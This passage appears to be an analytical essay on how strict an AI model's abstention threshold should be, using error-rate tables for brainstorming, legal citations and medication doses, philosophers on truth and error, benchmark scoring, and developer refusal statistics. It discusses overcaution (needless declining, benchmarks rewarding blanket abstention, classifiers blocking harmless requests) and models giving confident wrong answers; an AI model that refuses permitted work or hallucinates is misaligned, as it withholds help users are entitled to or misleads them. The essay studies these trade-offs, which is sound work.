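### Brainstorming, legal citations and medication doses

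Suppose one assistant suggests names for a bakery, finds court cases to support a legal argument and answers questions about medication doses. Its critic follows the bell-curve model used earlier, with the scores of right and wrong answers centred 2.12 standard deviations apart. The base rates and costs in this table are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Use | π | c | Best α | Best β |
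|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 30% | 0.1V | 4% | 35% |
| Legal citations | 80% | 5V | 17% | 12% |
| Medication doses | 95% | 99V | 39% | 3% |

The next table shows the net value of 1,000 answers, in units of V, for each of these settings in all three uses. A system that declines everything scores zero.

| Setting | Brainstorming | Legal citations | Medication doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (best for brainstorming) | 263 | 414 | −842 |
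| Middle (best for citations) | 241 | 542 | 185 |
| Strict (best for doses) | 181 | 456 | 417 |
| No critic | 230 | −200 | −4,000 |

Premise 3 holds easily here. An assistant with the brainstorming setting does more harm on questions about doses than if it never answered them, and one with the dose setting does worse at brainstorming than it would with no critic.

Brainstorming fits the framework least well. When a user asks for name ideas, a "right" name is only one the user likes, so α and β are hard to measure. A bad name takes only a second to cross out, and it may even prompt a good one. In that case c, the penalty for a bad suggestion, is negative, and adding a critic can only make the results worse.

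For doses, c depends heavily on who is asking. A pharmacist who looks up every dose anyway will catch most errors, but a parent with a feverish child at midnight may not. The calculation also treats declining as worth zero, but if the parent will guess when the assistant declines, declining does harm too. The assistant should then answer somewhat more readily than the table suggests.

A bad citation can do more harm as filing approaches. While a lawyer is still drafting and will read every case, an invented case wastes a few minutes. On the day of filing, it could lead to a court sanction. If this harm, c, rises from 5V to 50V, the best setting refutes 55% of the correct citations instead of 17%.

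The critic's false alarm rate can also change. In the study by Kim and colleagues, false alarm rates rose on recent papers, and one model's rate changed within months with the same prompt. An operator who kept the same settings would therefore have ended up at a different operating point.

The better a critic discriminates, the less a shared operating point loses. A critic that made no mistakes would have one operating point that suited every use. If the two groups of scores were 4 standard deviations apart instead of 2.12, using the citation setting for doses would lose about 30V per 1,000 answers, compared with 232V in the table.

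### James on truth and error

The conflict between the two errors is much older than language models. William James argued in *The Will To Believe* (1897) that "we must know the truth" and "we must avoid error" are separate commandments, and that a person can obey one at the expense of the other. He was answering W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Believing nothing avoids every error but misses every truth, while believing everything gets all the truths along with all the errors, and these two extremes correspond to the two corners of the ROC curve.

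James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. He also argued that caution involves feeling, because the fear of being wrong is a passion, as is the hope of being right. In the terms used here, a strict controller applies a very high penalty to error, even if its designer never thought about penalties, so it is not neutral between V and c.

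James thought that scientists can usually wait for more evidence, because nothing urgent depends on their deciding today, but that a judge has to decide on the best evidence available at the time. He permitted belief without sufficient evidence only for choices that a person cannot avoid or postpone, that matter a great deal, and that evidence cannot settle. A question about the date of a court case meets almost none of these conditions.

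James was also writing about a person's own beliefs, whereas an assistant's wrong answer about a dose can injure someone who never agreed to the risk. So his remark that our errors are not "such awfully solemn things" applies better to the bakery names than to the child's medicine.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Levi

Richard Rudner applied the point to science in a 1953 paper, "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should demand much stronger evidence about the drug. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves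 a value judgement, even if the scientist never mentions values.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that the scientist's job is to report how probable a hypothesis is, not to accept it, and that other people should decide how to act on the number. His main reason was that everyone can use a probability, while no single decision to accept the hypothesis could be right for every use, and the scientist can't know all the uses. A batch of vaccine, for example, might go to children or to animals, and the two uses call for different levels of certainty that it is safe.

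Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9, and had to decide when the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. Jeffrey seems right as a point of logic, but a practical version of Rudner's objection still holds. Someone has to decide how many samples to take, how many checks to run and when to stop, and it makes sense to put more effort into a number that a nurse will use than into one for a pub quiz.

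Isaac Levi took a position between them in his 1960 paper "Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?". He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that they have to weigh practical consequences when they do. A person can accept a hypothesis as true for inquiry without deciding to risk a life on it. Inquirers do have to choose a *degree of caution*, meaning how much risk of error they will take to gain information.

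Levi gave this a mathematical form in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). In the simplest version there are n possible answers, exactly one of them true, and the inquirer chooses a number q between 0 and 1, with a lower q for more caution. Keeping k of the answers open has the value

(probability that the true answer is among the k) − q × k/n

Each extra answer kept open adds its own probability but subtracts q/n, because the conclusion becomes less informative. So the inquirer should rule out every answer with a probability below q/n.

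Suppose that one of four courts decided a case, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. At q = 1, the cut-off is 25% and the inquirer names a single court. At q = 0.5, the cut-off is 12.5% and the inquirer concludes that it was one of the two most probable courts. At q = 0.2, three courts remain. At q = 0.1, no court falls below the cut-off, and the inquirer suspends judgement.

This lets the system give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be true, an option the strict controller lacks because it gives either one definite answer or none. A lawyer can use an answer that names two possible courts. But Levi's q reflects only the aims of inquiry, and the lawyer also has practical aims, so someone still has to choose q with those in mind. Vaguer answers are also of limited use for doses, because nobody can measure out a dose from "either 5 or 50 milligrams."

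### Reporting a probability instead of declining

A system can implement Jeffrey's proposal directly by always answering, stating its confidence and letting each user apply their own threshold, so the developer never has to choose an operating point.

This works well for brainstorming, where the number hardly matters. It works acceptably for citations, because a lawyer can use the confidence figures to decide which cases to check first. It fails in three situations.

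A high confidence threshold can fail when the confidence is poorly calibrated. A nurse who acts only on answers marked 99% certain can still do more harm than good if only 95% of them are right. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested were overconfident at high targets. High thresholds are also the hardest to verify, because certifying a very low error rate takes hundreds of answers without an error.

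The reader needs a decision. A probability of 93% doesn't tell a parent whether to give a second spoonful of medicine at midnight unless the parent can judge how bad each mistake would be, and few people can. A good doctor would turn the probability into advice, which means choosing a threshold on the parent's behalf. Jeffrey wanted to take that task away from the expert.

Some actions can't be scaled to match confidence. An investor who is 70% sure can buy a smaller holding, but a lawyer must either cite a case or leave it out. Halving a dose isn't a cautious compromise either, since it may leave an infection untreated. The problem is sharpest when the system itself acts. An agent that is 80% sure a customer wants to cancel a flight can't partly cancel it, and no reader weighs the agent's confidence before it acts.

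A single number can also hide the reason for the doubt. *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration* (Walsh, 2026) argues that two beliefs held with equal confidence may call for different actions if they rest on different evidence. For example, a system might be 70% confident in a citation because two databases disagree, or because it found only one weak source. The user should find out which database is wrong in the first case and look for more sources in the second. A reported probability is therefore more useful with a sentence explaining where it came from.

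### A dial, a default, a worst-case rule or a fixed limit

If somebody has to choose the threshold, it could be the user, the developer or a general rule.

A *dial* lets each user set the strictness. Labels such as "careful" and "creative" tell the user little, so the dial should show measured results. For the legal citations above, the three settings would read like this:

| Setting | Share of citations released | Share of those that are wrong |
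|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 8.4% |
| Middle | 69% | 3.5% |
| Strict | 50% | 1.3% |

A lawyer could choose between these without knowing about V and c. But the figures hold only for citations like the ones the developer tested, so each kind of use needs its own set of labelled questions. The operating point must also be adjustable, as it is with a threshold on a score. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained to abstain could not be adjusted much after training.

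A deeper problem is that the person turning the dial may not be the one harmed by an error. A hurried lawyer gains from a quick list of cases, while the client and the court suffer if one of them is invented. The user sets the dial according to their own V and c, which can be quite different from other people's. An operator could limit how far the dial turns, but would then be choosing part of the setting.

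A *stated default* is a setting that the developer picks and publishes. Many people never change a default, so most users may end up with it. Publishing the setting lets them see that someone chose it and how often to expect an error, but doesn't make it right for them.

A developer can set several defaults and choose between them by the type of question. Wen and colleagues' formal definition of abstention allows this, since the designer decides how to combine the signals for each application. But sorting questions adds a new source of error. A request for "ideas for a toddler's travel kit" looks like brainstorming, but the reply may well include a dose of paracetamol.

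In a small simulation, Walsh compared controllers that kept a fixed amount of detail about the evidence behind each belief with controllers that adjusted the amount to the stakes. The adjusting controllers earned the most in total. The fixed controller that kept a high level of detail was the most accurate when it committed to an answer, but it earned less because the detail used more resources and slowed its learning. This illustrates that the most accurate system need not be the most useful. However, the simulation varied how much detail to keep, not how strict to be, and one author designed both the theory and the test.

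An operator who doesn't know which use the system will serve can apply a *worst-case rule*, which means finding each setting's worst result across the three uses and choosing the setting where that result is highest. If a right answer has the same value in all three uses, the worst results in the earlier table are −842 for the lenient setting, 185 for the middle setting and 181 for the strict setting, so the operator would choose the middle setting by a narrow margin.

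Another version of the rule is to minimize the largest *regret*, the gap between a setting's result and the best result possible in that use. The largest regret is 1,259 for the lenient setting, 232 for the middle one and 87 for the strict one, so this version favors the strict setting. The two versions lead to different choices, though both seem prudent.

Neither rule is stable. Adding one rare use with a π of 95% and a c of 10,000V changes the strict setting's worst result to about −16,000. Declining everything then has the best worst case, so the most extreme use on the list determines the setting for the bakery names. Both rules also depend on a right answer being worth the same in every use. Without a common unit, an operator can't compare a loss on doses with a loss on citations.

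A *fixed limit on one error rate* lets an operator choose a setting without stating how much each error matters. An operator could require β to be at most 3.3%, the strict setting's value, and then keep α as low as possible. But the limit still implies a value of c relative to V, and that value changes with the base rate. The strict setting is the best choice for doses if c is 99V, for citations if c is about 21V, and for brainstorming if c is about 2.2V. An operator who applies the same limit to all three uses therefore weighs errors differently in each, probably without intending to.

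Outsiders can check whether a system meets a fixed limit, which is a strong advantage because nobody can check whether a developer weighed the consequences sincerely. That may be reason enough to impose a limit on doses, where errors affect people who had no say in the setting.

### Settings that are worse for everyone

Some operating points are worse than others for every user, even though no single one suits every use. Raising α withholds more right answers, and raising β releases more wrong ones. An operating point is *dominated* if another has both a lower α and a lower β. The dominated point is worse whatever V, c and π are, as long as right answers have some value and wrong ones do some harm.

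In Kim and colleagues' test of citation checkers, GPT-5.1 flagged more valid references than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and caught fewer bad ones. On those references and with that prompt, the only reasons to prefer GPT-5.1 were ones other than accuracy, such as price or speed. Sonnet caught more bad references than the more lenient Gemini 2.5 Pro but also flagged more valid ones, so the choice between them depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

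An operating point can also be worse than a mixture of two others. If a system releases a good model's answers to a random two thirds of questions and declines the rest, it gives two thirds of the model's right answers and two thirds of its wrong ones. This system is useful only as a baseline, and any method of abstaining ought to beat it. In published benchmark results, some well-regarded models have failed to beat it.

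### The prices in public tests

A test that counts only right answers sets c to zero. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index runs from −100 to 100, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, so c in effect equals V.

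The company Artificial Analysis runs the test and publishes three rankings from it: the share of all questions answered correctly, the index (now called the net score), and the *hallucination rate*. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering only in part. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, a different model led each ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, against 46 for Fable. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon.

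We can calculate the first two models' results from the published figures. Fable got 68% of questions right and 22% wrong, and gave no full answer on the other 10%. Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer on about 37%. The table shows their value per 100 questions, in units of V, at three penalties for a wrong answer.

| Price of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
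|---|---|---|
| c = 0 (accuracy only) | 68 | 59 |
| c = V (net score) | 46 | 54 |
| c = 9V | −130 | 18 |

Fable and Carbon are equally useful when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is a little over half of V, the value of a right one. These figures favor Fable for someone looking for ideas and Carbon for someone who would be hurt by a wrong answer. Argon is not among the top three on the net score, so it got at most about 48% right. It could overtake Carbon only if c were at least roughly four times V.

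Artificial Analysis chose a penalty equal to V and applies it to health, law and software questions alike. A developer who trained a model to do well on the net score would teach it to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure. That threshold is far too low for questions about drug doses.

Ranking models by hallucination rate alone rewards too much abstention, because a model that declines every question gets a perfect score. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on this measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with a rate of 1% on the older set of 6,000 questions. Its name suggests it has only about one billion parameters, and it did not appear among the leaders on accuracy or on the index.

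The hallucination rate can also mislead about large models. When the index launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated less, while those from OpenAI and xAI relied on higher accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points despite a hallucination rate of 88%, as The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

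Gemini got more questions right than Opus, although that rate makes it look worse. Gemini got about 54% right and 41% wrong, while Opus got 36% right and, by the same arithmetic, about 31% wrong. If Gemini had declined a third of the questions at random, it would have matched Opus's 36% right with only 27% wrong. Opus did decline more often, but that didn't make up for its lower accuracy, and no values of V and c make it a better choice than Gemini with random abstention.

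Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Version 5.0.1 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In June the weights were 8% and 4%, the same ratio (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most of the other tests in the index give no credit for "I don't know". On HLE-Diamond, for instance, a set of 1,000 very hard questions with a weight of 10%, a model scores only for right answers.

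The two Omniscience components together do not apply a fixed penalty to each error. A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 available points, while Fable would get about 8.4 and Carbon about 10.3. If Fable correctly answered another 1% of the questions, ones on which it now declines, its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, because the same number of wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. The loss on that component would slightly outweigh the gain in accuracy, lowering Fable's total by about 0.01 points. The effect is tiny, but a scoring rule should not penalise a correct answer.

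### What developers say about needless declining

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents deal mostly with refusal, where the danger is harm rather than error, but developers still have to weigh the same two kinds of mistake when writing them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) compares clear rules with good judgement. Rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. But they can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can lead to bad results where they don't serve their purpose. A strict controller with one fixed setting has the same strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, which amounts to letting the operating point vary with the case.

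Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and that the risk of too much caution is as real as the risk of harm or dishonesty. An unhelpful reply has drawbacks even when it avoids a harm, which means that V is above zero in the notation used here. The two risks may still differ in size, and Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh them.

The 2025 text of OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This is more detailed than a ranking of right, none and wrong because it treats hedging as reducing both the value of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one.

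The range of confidence in which a hedged answer is best depends on numbers that the ranking doesn't provide. Suppose that the harm of a wrong answer (c) is four times the value of a right one (V), and that a hedge reduces the value of a right answer by a tenth but halves the harm of a wrong one. Without hedging, the system should answer when it is more than 80% sure. With hedging, it should decline below 69%, give a hedged answer between 69% and 95%, and answer plainly above 95%. If users ignore the hedge, it prevents no harm, and the threshold for answering returns to 80% or slightly higher.

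How often a developer's system refuses harmless requests shows more about the developer's priorities than general statements do. Anthropic published some of these rates in 2025 for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, chiefly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but blocked far too many harmless requests. A revised version reduced the success rate of artificial attacks in tests from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for a newer system.

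Even with a false-positive rate this low, most blocks can be mistakes. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are dangerous and the classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, it makes about 500 false blocks, which is 84% of all its blocks. At 0.38%, it makes about 3,800 false blocks, or 98% of the total. At the lower rate, the classifier is worth using if letting a dangerous request through is more than about 5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. At the higher rate, it has to be more than about 40 times as bad. Helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands easily meets both thresholds, but letting a mildly rude request through might not meet even the lower one.
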